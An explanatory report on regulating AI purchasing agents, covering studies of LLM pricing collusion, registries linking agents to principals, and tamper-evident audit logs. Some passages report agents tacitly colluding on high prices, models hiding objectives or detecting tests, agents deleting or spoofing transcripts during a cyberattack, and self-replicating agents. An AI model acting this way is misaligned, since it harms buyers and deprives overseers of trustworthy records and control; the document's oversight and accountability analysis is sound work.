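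The third case can arise even when every agent understands and follows its instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which two sellers each left pricing to a GPT-4 agent. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Each could leave itself notes for the next round, but the agents could communicate with each other only through their prices.

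Every agent had the same top priority, to maximise its user's long-run profit. Fish and colleagues varied a few lines of the instructions. One version told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and the other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran 21 markets with each version. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but they were much higher with the profitability wording, and profits were close to what a single owner of both firms could have earned.

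The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each version whether a lower price would typically sell more, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. Those with the profitability wording wrote more about avoiding price wars. When the researchers added a sentence about avoiding a price war to an agent's notes, the agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup.

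In economic theory, sellers that maximise long-run profit can end up charging either a high price or a competitive one, so the declared objective alone does not determine the price. Suppose two sellers of identical chairs can share a profit of $1,000 a week if both charge the monopoly price. A seller that slightly undercuts the other takes nearly the whole $1,000 this week, but the price war that follows leaves both with nothing. Keeping the price high earns each seller 500 + 500γ + 500γ² + …, which equals 500 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ discounts later profit as before. This is at least $1,000 when γ is ½ or more, so patient sellers can sustain the high price. They can also get stuck at the competitive price, because a seller that raises its price alone loses its customers.

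The same theory predicts that impatient sellers will find it harder to sustain high prices. Fish and colleagues tested this by adding to the undercutting version a statement that profit is always better sooner than later. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685 times the cost of the product. A regulator comparing two filings could easily misjudge which wording matters, since this statement had little effect while a phrase that looked innocuous had a large one.

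The results have held up with newer models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2. If the product costs the seller 1, the competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The agents charged 1.79 on average. At the same ratios, 40 chairs that cost the seller $80 each would cost the firm $5,728 instead of the competitive price of $4,704. The firm's agent would stay within its $6,000 limit and have no obvious way to tell that the price was too high. In a follow-up paper, Fish and others found that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models also tend to charge high prices, to varying degrees.

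Much of an agent's behavior depends on facts that no seller would put in its own filing, such as the number of competing sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers' agents took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained high prices, three took 208, and four took 542. Five sellers' agents did not reach them within 1,000 rounds in any of the ten runs. Adding a fifth seller therefore changes the outcome even though the other four sellers' registered objectives stay the same.

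An agent's technical set-up also affects how it behaves. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, which normally drives prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and posted a new price every round kept prices high. Agents moved towards the competitive level when they worked from summaries and drew prices at random from a set they updated only occasionally. In some markets that mixed the two designs, one agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both stayed above cost. The designs differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which feature matters most. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine more than the prompt and the underlying model, whereas a register of objectives would leave out even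 the model.

Buyers' agents can also distort a market. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, customers' agents negotiate with and buy from businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. If every firm's agent shops for "good value" in this way, furniture sellers will invest in quick replies instead of better chairs. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated market in which agents trade work with each other, local rule changes could have unintended effects on behaviour and welfare across the whole market.

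### The declaration as a standard

A declaration that predicts little about an agent's behavior can still be useful for judging what the agent did. A company's founding documents are little use for forecasting its sales, but a shareholder or a court can use them to show that a particular act fell outside the company's stated purpose. A dated declaration would allow the same judgment about an agent's acts, and would prevent the firm or the provider from redefining the goal after something went wrong.

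This works best against hidden objectives. Suppose the provider declares that its agent chooses on price and quality, but the records show that it kept passing over cheaper, equally good chairs from sellers that pay no commission. The firm could then show a breach without proving anything about what the model had learned. The AuditBench results make this approach more attractive, because finding the hidden objective itself is unreliable.

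The standard is weaker where the declaration leaves something out. An agent that lies to a seller about having a rival offer has not breached "buy 40 office chairs for at most $6,000". The filing would also need a rule about conduct, such as a ban on false statements to sellers. Fraud law may forbid the lie even without a register.

High prices among sellers' agents are the hardest case, because each seller can point out that its agent acted as described in the filing. Adding "does not collude" to the filing would not help much. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, is firmly told no, and uses it for pricing in good faith. Such a merchant could sign the declaration honestly and still charge near-monopoly prices. Prosecutors may not be sympathetic. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in a May 2026 speech, which Fish and colleagues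 quote, that "'The model did it' is not compliance". However, he was holding companies to competition law, which applies regardless of what they register.

Company law also shows how a requirement to state a purpose can become meaningless. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, lets a company state its purpose as any lawful act or activity, which is very hard to act outside. If providers could register an objective as vague as "helps businesses buy things", most of them probably would. A register would therefore need to require a minimum level of detail, such as machine-checkable limits.

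### Testing to go with the filing

If regulators want a forecast as well as a standard, they need test results for the system as the provider deploys it. The results by Bichler and colleagues suggest recording the model version, the full prompt, the agent's memory, the market data it sees and how often it acts. A change to any of these would require a new test, much as ESMA expects one after a material change to a trading algorithm.

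The test should also vary details that look irrelevant. A provider could run the chair order with ten paraphrases of the same instruction, with two sellers and with five, and with a nearly exhausted budget. If the agent's honesty or the price it pays changes sharply between versions, the declared objective is a poor guide to this agent's behavior.

Running each test once is not enough, because the same agent can act differently each time. Suppose it lies to a seller in 1% of orders. There is a 37% chance that a test of 100 orders will contain no lies (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and it takes 299 orders to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Running that many is practical in a simulation, but the calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

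Checking that assumption is harder. Telling the agent in its prompt that nobody is watching is not a reliable check, because Højmark and colleagues found that models may recognise such a statement as a test. Their own method, which retrains two copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs, needs the provider's cooperation. So does the most successful tool in AuditBench, if the provider offers customers only a chat interface. A filing rule could require providers to give independent auditors the access these methods need before an agent handles large sums. It could also require providers to publish how many hidden behaviours the same auditors found in models where the answer was known, so that regulators can judge how reliable a clean result is.

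Testing a single agent will not reveal what happens when hundreds of them interact. *BazaarBench* (2026) suggests how a regulator might find out. It simulates a second-hand marketplace with 100 agents for 30 days, using items and prices from eBay, and saves the state of the market. It then switches 20 of the agents to a different model and leaves the other 80 unchanged. A competition authority could run a similar test before a popular purchasing agent gets a major update, if the providers of the other agents agreed to take part.

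## How is a registered agent tied to someone who answers for it?

A declared objective is of little use to a seller who cannot find out whose agent placed the order. If the furniture seller ships the 40 chairs and the buyer's bank then reverses the payment, the seller needs the name of a person or company and an address where a court can send papers. Scholars disagree about whether users or developers should pay for the harm agents do, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) points out that every position in that debate assumes someone has already identified the agent.

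Training cannot link an agent to the firm behind it, because even a well-behaved agent may leave no trace of that firm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks beyond changes to an agent's behaviour to the systems around it.

### Models, providers, orders and agents

A register of models mainly helps governments. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes one that Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed in July 2023. Developers of the most advanced models would tell a national registry, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran, and what they know about the model's capabilities and risks. But thousands of firms may run purchasing agents on the same model, so a seller could not tell from the model's entry which firm had placed an order.

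A register of providers has the same limitation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that this requirement probably leaves out most AI agents. Even if the requirement covered the chair agent, the database entry would lead only to the company that supplied it.

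Identifiers on individual orders, which India requires for algorithmic trades, are more precise. They work there because every trade passes through an exchange that can reject it, but furniture orders go directly to thousands of separate sellers.

Most current proposals therefore call for registering the agent itself and linking it to a principal. This requires a way to decide what counts as one agent.

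### Why agents are hard to count

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A household assistant, asked to speed up the internet connection, makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The records list a "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" that nobody claims, and the small agents no longer exist.

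It is unclear whether the 17 copies are one agent or 17, or whether closely cooperating models from different companies should count as one. An agent may last for a single task or for years, and its owner may replace its model, prompt and memory one after another while it keeps running. It is also hard to say which copy continues the original, because a copy may include only the weights, or also the prompt and the whole conversation so far. Inspecting the weights doesn't settle these questions, since nobody can yet reliably read an agent's goals from them.

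Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an action to the person or company behind it, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into separate agents with stable goals so that the law can penalise the agents themselves. They use twins to illustrate the need for thick identity. If Anna is always punished for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. To establish both kinds of identity, they propose a new kind of company that people own and AI agents run.

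The furniture seller needs only thin identity, so copies of an agent are manageable. In Arbel and colleagues' scheme, whoever holds the main key can issue limited tokens to copies. One copy might be allowed to spend up to $100, and another only to read network settings. The seller checks that the token traces back to a registered key and doesn't have to decide whether two copies are the same agent.

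Blycha and colleagues propose recording each copy of an agent as a child entry under the agent that made it, with permissions no wider than its parent's. That rule does not limit the total across copies, so duplicates of the chair agent would still need a shared ceiling, which Blycha and colleagues include among their safeguards for military systems that replicate.

Responsibility is harder to assign when agents merge. Suppose the chair agent merges with another firm's agent to get a bulk discount on 100 chairs, and nobody pays. The seller could claim payment for 40 chairs from one firm and 60 from the other, or for the whole order from either. Hadfield and colleagues say an ID system should track an agent's ancestry and authorisations, however long it exists, but they do not specify how. One workable rule would be to cancel both agents' register entries when they merge and require a new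 one, in which each firm agrees to its share of the liability.

### The August 2026 design, step by step

The design from the August workshop would handle the chair order like this:

1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to the firm as its principal.
2. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), a code that points to the firm without revealing its name.
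3. The registry also stores a profile of the agent. A "bill of materials" lists the underlying models, the evaluations they have been through and the provider. Other fields identify the principal and set out what the agent may do and who approved it.
4. The agent contacts a seller, who can ignore its identity, confirm only that the PPID exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. The agent may have to permit such queries.
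5. If the agent causes harm, the seller can go through legal process to obtain the firm's identity from the registry or an escrow holder.

"Pairwise" normally means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same party, so two furniture sellers could not compare records and discover that the same agent had asked both for a quote. Hadfield and colleagues liken the identifier to a licence plate, although everyone sees the same plate. This privacy also means that a seller cheated by the agent cannot usefully warn the others, because they know the agent by different identifiers. Sellers would have to send complaints to the registry, which can connect the identifiers.

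The pseudonym does little to hide a firm's identity once it buys something bulky, because the seller needs a delivery address. It is more useful while the agent is comparing sellers. If the agent asks ten sellers for a quote, the nine that lose the sale don't need to learn which firm was asking.

The optional checks let sellers match their caution to the risk. A seller paid in advance might skip them, but one giving 30 days' credit on a $5,900 order would want to see the agent's authorisation and probably the firm's name. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for activities such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

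Hadfield and colleagues justify the design partly by citing a July 2026 cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI without a register. The researchers worry more about agents whose operators conceal their involvement and agents with no human principal. These agents are also the least likely to register voluntarily.

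### What would make firms register?

Hadfield would use the law to tie agents to someone who answers for them. A court can hear a case against a company partly because the company had to file an address for legal papers before it could do business. Registering agents would give courts the same starting point, whichever liability rule a legislature later chose. Hadfield would also penalise counterparties that fail to check an agent's registration, just as employers are penalised for not checking that a new worker may legally work. Suspending an agent's registration would then quickly shut it out of the market.

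Hadfield accepts that private registries could manage relations among their members, but argues that they cannot handle harm to outsiders. For example, a badly written purchasing agent could overwhelm the website of a small shop that never joined the agent's registry. The voluntary August design, which Hadfield co-wrote, fits this view if it is a first step, but by the same reasoning it would not protect the shop.

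In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) instead relies on incentives to register, with three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records attributes such as the agent's function and the deployer responsible for it. In return, the deployer gets legal protections, including limited liability, though courts could still reach the owner's assets in cases of abuse. Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees money to pay claims, and a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the records to support an insurance market, which would attract more registrations without a government mandate.

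Limited liability should appeal to a furniture buyer with assets to protect, but a fraudster who plans to disappear doesn't need it. Limited liability also weakens the link that registration is meant to create, since the seller might find the firm's name in the register and still recover only part of the loss. The bond corrects this, but only in the top tier.

Blycha and colleagues would require agents to be registered before they engage in economic activity, just as companies and vehicles on public roads must be registered. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, whoever creates an agent registers it at creation and ties it to a legal person and to machine-readable documents that define its authority. Software checks each consequential act against these documents before the agent can proceed, and counterparties' systems refuse agents without a valid registration. A company could start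 refusing such agents without waiting for a law.

The proposal is the most demanding of the three, and little evidence supports it so far. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. A country that adopted the system would also depend on whoever controls how the protocols are specified and certified. For now, that is their developer, Nooriam.

Singapore's approach is more modest. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied where necessary to a supervising agent, a person or a department. That link would help the firm work out which department sent the chair agent, but the seller would have no public register to consult. Singapore already has digital identities for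 residents and businesses, but Blycha and colleagues report that no national digital identity system in force yet covers AI agents.

| Scheme | Reason to register | Who checks | Who can identify the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, August 2026 | Counterparties may ask for it | Counterparties, if they choose | The registry or escrow holder, and others through legal process |
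| Hadfield | Legal duty | Counterparties, under threat of penalties | Anyone who consults the public record |
| Werbach | Legal protection | Courts, insurers and counterparties | Users of the record, from the standard tier up |
| Blycha and colleagues | Agents cannot trade without it | Each party's software, before each act | The registrar, which discloses the name as the law provides |
| Singapore's framework | Good practice | The organisation itself | The organisation |

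Desai and Riedl (2026) are more sceptical that agents need new rules modelled on those for people. They argue that existing software design already addresses several concerns about agents, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. They point to client-server architecture, in which one program sends requests and another accepts or refuses them. The furniture seller's server can already refuse an order from anyone without an account and a valid card, and the card issuer knows who holds the card.

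A register would therefore add little to an ordinary card purchase. It would help more when the seller extends credit, when agents negotiate without an account, or when an agent harms someone it never dealt with.

### Privacy, cost and false entries

A register could become a surveillance system even if it never publishes a name. If sellers query it before each sale, its operator can see which agents deal with which sellers and when, and could reconstruct much of a firm's purchasing. Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to card payments, where the merchant sees a valid card and the issuing bank keeps the link to the cardholder private unless legal process compels disclosure. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the bank also has a record of every payment.

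Blycha and colleagues reduce the privacy problem with signed credentials that a seller can verify without contacting the registry each time. Anyone can search their public record for an agent, but the record omits the principal's name. The privacy gain depends on omitting spending limits too, but Arbel and colleagues suggest that a register could include such a limit, for example by showing that an agent may commit its owner to at most $10,000.

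People who use no agents could also lose some privacy. Arbel and colleagues say their rules would put no new identification burden on humans buying for themselves. But an agent that logs in with its owner's password can look just like a person, so a seller with a legal duty to check agents might ask every customer to prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this kind of friction.

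The cost of registration is a particular concern for people who run their own agents. The open-source agent OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot, runs on a user's own machine and can read email and execute commands. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that it had more than 260,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026. Stars are more like bookmarks than a count of users, but they suggest how many hobbyists a registration duty might affect.

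Hadfield argues that disclosure should not be a major burden on developers, large or small, but that argument concerns the few most advanced models and does not carry over to every agent on a home computer. Arbel and colleagues cite a model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 subagents on one task. At $1 per registration, a single errand could cost $100 in fees. A flat fee for each principal, with free automatic entries for copies, would avoid this. Lawmakers could also adopt Arbel and colleagues' lighter option and require registration only in high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

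A more basic problem is that a thief could register an agent in the name of a real furniture buyer, and the agent's signatures would still be valid. The August design does not explain how the registry would confirm that the named firm had agreed to the registration. Hadfield proposes penalties for fraudulent or incomplete filings in the model register, but these deter only people the authorities can find.

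A registry could instead check applicants much as banks check new customers. National digital identities would make this cheaper, but their coverage varies. Blycha and colleagues note that the EU's digital identity wallet covers companies as well as people, Australia's system verifies only individuals, and the United States has no federal digital identity law.

Even an accurate registry entry may lead a seller to a company with no money. The seller would then have nobody worth suing unless the scheme also required a bond or insurance.

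### Agents that never register

Registration affects unregistered agents only if the people they deal with turn them away. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary refusals will not be enough. Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with the agent. Some agents will present false credentials. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, want anonymity themselves. Others would rather not check, because it costs money and may lose them a sale.

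A few sellers that accept unregistered agents can undo the efforts of those that refuse them. Suppose an unregistered agent approaches ten furniture sellers, and each has a 90% chance of refusing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If another product has only three suitable suppliers, with the same chance of refusal, this falls to about 27%. Exclusion therefore works better where there are few suppliers, as in banking and computing power, than in markets with many, such as furniture.

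The lenient seller also has a financial reason to stay lenient. If the order brings a profit of $1,000 and inspectors catch 5% of unverified sales, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 to make refusing the better choice. Arbel and colleagues would require agents to register and businesses to verify them, and might make a business that failed to verify jointly liable for the harm. Such liability would give the seller a reason to consider harm to others as well as its own risk of not being paid.

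Some agents might steal computing power instead of buying it. Blycha and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines in a small network in four of five trials, though the testers had made breaking in trivially easy. A register cannot stop such theft. Refusing to deal with unregistered agents would affect such an agent only when it tried to buy something or sell its work.

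Payment is the most useful place to check, because most commerce passes through it and banks already have to identify their customers. Agents could avoid that check by using cryptocurrency, which Hadfield and colleagues describe as having no significant barrier to entry, no identity layer, no way to reverse transactions and no oversight. An unregistered agent could earn cryptocurrency for online work and spend it on computing power without opening a bank account. It would have more trouble buying 40 chairs, because someone has to deliver them to an address.

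Tighter rules on regulated payments could make that route more attractive. An article in Fortune (2026) made a similar prediction while arguing for a new Delaware legal entity. It warned that agent commerce would move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure if the United States offered it no accountable legal status.

Hadfield and colleagues think that identity checks across the economy would be burdensome and hard to enforce evenly. They suggest that AI companies train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly authorises it. This could restrain mainstream agents, but anyone can modify an open model. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of one of OpenAI's public models in which users had already removed most of the safeguards.

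## What should an agent's audit log contain, and how is tampering detected?

A register shows a seller which firm an agent works for, but not what the agent ordered or who allowed it. The audit log records those facts. The firm would need the log if, for example, its agent had paid $5,900 for chairs when another approved seller had offered equally good ones for $4,800.

Ordinary software around the agent should write the log, because a language model's own account of what it did may be wrong. The agent should not be able to edit the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts.

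### One entry for the chair order

A useful entry has eight fields. For the chair order, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 December 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | Whether the agent met the Friday deadline |
| Agent and version | Chair agent, copy 1; model version; hash of the system prompt | Which copy acted, and whether the provider had changed it |
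| Principal | The firm, through its office manager | Who has to pay |
| Action and arguments | Place an order: 40 office chairs, seller A, $5,900 with delivery and tax | What the agent ordered |
| Authority | Monday's signed instruction: at most $6,000, approved sellers, ends Friday 17:00 | Whether the order was within scope |
| Decision | Allowed | Whether the firm's own checks worked |
| Result | Seller A accepted the order | Whether there was a sale |
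| Shared identifier | PO-4471, also in the seller's and the bank's records | Which invoice and payment belong to this order |

Arguments are the details an agent passes to other software with a request. A log without them is of little use in a dispute, because "placed an order" doesn't show whether the agent ordered 40 chairs or 400.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes logging software that divides the action further, recording separately what the model proposed, what command ran, and what changed as a result. If the model asked for 40 chairs and a software fault turned this into 400, the firm could find out where the error arose. Each entry also records which rules the action was checked against, whether a person approved it, what material the agent had read, which versions of the code were running, and which other agent, if any, had delegated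 the task. The list of material would help the firm investigate a prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text from an outside source, such as a product page, as an instruction.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it. The firm loses a clue to why the agent passed over the cheaper chairs, but the list of offers the agent retrieved is better evidence that it did so.

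A log can be almost useless to auditors without the shared identifier. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that used an agent in checking customers' identities. The logs of the agent's requests to other software were good enough for fixing faults, but auditors who started from an applicant's case number could not reliably find the documents and checks behind the decision on that applicant. After the institution made every request carry the case number, its auditors could reconstruct the full sequence for any applicant.

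Delegation between agents makes tracing harder. If the chair agent passes the payment to a second agent, both may hold valid credentials, but no record may connect the payment to the office manager's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a payment is more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it looks legitimate. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. In Agent Flight Recorder, the second agent's entry would include the hash of the chair agent's entry requesting the payment, so an investigator could trace the payment back to that request.

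Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the single entry in which a safety rule had checked a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, 78 of them irrelevant, while searching the right field returned only the correct one. They designed both the incident and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in a real investigation.

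### What AIMS and the EU AI Act require

The nearest thing to an agreed minimum is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. One of its working groups adopted a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and the draft that replaced it is known as AIMS. The July 2026 text by Kasselman and colleagues requires a log to record at least:

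- the agent's verified identifier
- the user or system for which it acts, if there is one
- the tool or resource it wants to use
- the action it requested and whether the system authorised it
- the time, and an identifier that links related records
- any assessment of risk, or of the agent's security, that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal or correction of access, and the cause.

The seven fields in the AIMS minimum cover most of the chair entry, but not the action's arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the fields include the action requested without the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met the minimum could therefore show that the chair agent placed an authorised order, but not that the order was for 40 chairs at $5,900. The minimum also omits the action's result.

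AIMS does cover two things that the chair entry lacks. If the bank blocked the payment because it suspected that someone had stolen the agent's token, the firm would need a record of both the suspicion and the block.

A companion proposal, the IETF's *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), would supply the missing arguments. A signed record commits to the exact text of the request the system authorised, and a second record commits to the request it then sent. If the order changed from 40 chairs to 400 in between, the two records would not match.

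AIMS also requires audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. It does not prescribe a method, and it leaves the retention period to whoever runs the system. As a draft, it has no legal force and binds only those who choose to follow it.

The EU AI Act is less specific. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which include some face recognition. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

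These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in employment or credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. The first group was due to comply by 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the date, according to the National Law Review.

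Article 12 would probably apply to an agent that decides whether to lend people money, but not to the chair agent, because buying office furniture is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. If it does apply, the lending agent's logs would have to be kept for at least six months, a minimum that *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) notes is set elsewhere in the Act.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. Many serious failures there come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs do not capture. For the chair order, a record of what the office manager saw before approving it would help. Agent Flight Recorder stores this along with the approver's identity and the time.

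### A chain of three entries

Tamper evidence usually starts with a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the text of entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data end to end.

A toy formula with small numbers shows how the chain works. To get each hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the dollar amount in the new entry, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 0. A real system would use SHA-256, since anyone could forge this formula with a little arithmetic. Suppose the provider's software logs two quotes and an order:

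| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seller A quotes $5,900 | 7 × 0 + 5,900 = 5,900 | 915 |
| 2. Seller B quotes $4,800 | 7 × 915 + 4,800 = 11,205 | 238 |
| 3. Agent orders from seller A for $5,900 | 7 × 238 + 5,900 = 7,566 | 587 |

Suppose the provider earns a commission from seller A and wants to hide the cheaper quote. It changes the $4,800 in the second entry to $6,200. Anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 641, but the log still contains 238. If the provider replaces 238 with 641, the third hash should be 417, but the log still contains 587. The provider has to replace the changed entry's hash and every hash after it to hide one change.

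The check works only if everyone turns an entry into exactly the same text. "$5,900" and "5900.00" mean the same to a person but have different hashes. Logging systems therefore standardize the order of the fields, the format of numbers and dates, and the character encoding before calculating the hash.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a real chain by editing, deleting, moving or inserting entries in 2,000 trials. The check detected every change, as the mathematics implies, and took 1.21 seconds to verify 100,000 entries.

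### Why someone else must hold a checkpoint

Speed also helps a dishonest provider, who could rebuild the whole chain in about four seconds at the rate Nakrani measured for a log of 100,000 entries (about 39 microseconds each). The new chain would contain the false $6,200 quote, have 417 as its third hash, and pass every internal check.

The remedy is for someone outside the provider to hold a checkpoint, which is the latest hash and the number of entries so far. Suppose the provider sends the firm a checkpoint on Wednesday evening showing that the hash of entry 3 is 587. If the provider presents a chain on Friday in which that hash is 417, the firm can tell that the chain has been changed. With SHA-256, the provider has no practical way to find different entries that produce the same hash. The checkpoint does not reveal the entries, so the provider could safely send copies to sellers or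 publish it.

Checkpoints also expose changes that a chain alone can miss. If the provider removes the last ten entries, the remaining chain is still valid. The provider could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the firm and the other to a regulator. Both would pass inspection, but the firm and the regulator would discover the difference if they compared checkpoints. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a chain alone detected none of the attempts to present a second version, while comparison with published checkpoints detected all of them.

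A checkpoint protects earlier entries only from changes made after it is issued. If the provider changes the quote on Wednesday afternoon and issues the checkpoint that evening, the checkpoint will match the false version. More frequent checkpoints leave less time for such changes, but they do not help if the software recorded a false quote in the first place or never recorded the quote.

### Proving that one order is in the log

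The furniture seller would also need the later entries to check its own order against the latest checkpoint in a chain, and those entries might include the firm's dealings with competing sellers. With a Merkle tree, the seller doesn't need them. The logging software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains. This hash, called the root, can serve as the checkpoint.

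With eight entries, the software calculates eight hashes, then four, two and one. Suppose the seller's order is entry 3. The log's owner gives the seller the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. Without seeing the other seven entries, the seller can hash its own order, combine the result with each of these three hashes in turn, and check that the final hash equals the root.

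Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The log itself would take up about 537 megabytes at 512 bytes per entry, the average in Agent Flight Recorder. Zhang built a working system with proofs of this kind for AI agents, and at 10,000 entries each proof was 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

A similar short proof can show that today's log extends yesterday's, with all the old entries unchanged and in the same order. A firm that kept only yesterday's root could use that proof to check that nobody had rewritten the records of earlier purchases.

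Certificate Transparency, which helps protect web browsing, is the main precedent. A browser connecting to a bank's website relies on a certificate, a signed file that links the site to a public key. A false certificate could let a criminal impersonate the bank, so Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, built as Merkle trees, where anyone can look for false ones. According to Zhang, it now protects billions of certificates.

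A Certificate Transparency log issues a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen that timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. An operator's failure to provide it is evidence that the log is not working correctly. A purchasing agent could give a seller the same kind of signed promise with each order, stating that the order will be logged.

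However, purchasing logs would attract much less scrutiny. Certificates are public, and a bank has a strong reason to search for false ones in its own name. Outsiders could not search a firm's private purchases even if the firm published every root. A seller could check its own orders, but probably nobody outside the firm would notice a change to a losing seller's quote.

### The cost of a tamper-evident log

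Agent Flight Recorder combines all of these methods. It links entries in a hash chain, groups them into batches, usually of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then hashes the root of each batch, Mₜ, together with the final hash of the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

This second chain shows whether anyone has removed an entire batch. The software publishes each 32-byte result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, but keeps the purchases private.

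Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the full system with a plain log in a standard text format:

| | Plain log | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per entry | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Time at the 99th percentile | 30.7 microseconds | about 30 milliseconds |
| Storage per entry | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The occasional 30-millisecond delay occurs when every hundredth entry closes a batch and the software has to build the tree and sign the result for publication. A commercial version could do some of this in the background, but the delay is already small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a language model or a seller's website.

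Publication costs depend heavily on the blockchain. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated $6,885 on Ethereum, a major public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the chair order produced 200 entries, publishing the two batches on the cheaper network would cost about half a cent. Smaller batches raise the total cost but leave less time for tampering. At one entry per second, a batch of 100 closes in 100 seconds and a batch of 10 closes in 10. With batches of 10, publishing 100,000 entries on the cheaper network would cost about $23.

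Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry because no later entry depended on it. The Merkle trees made these changes detectable too, but only once the entry's batch had closed.

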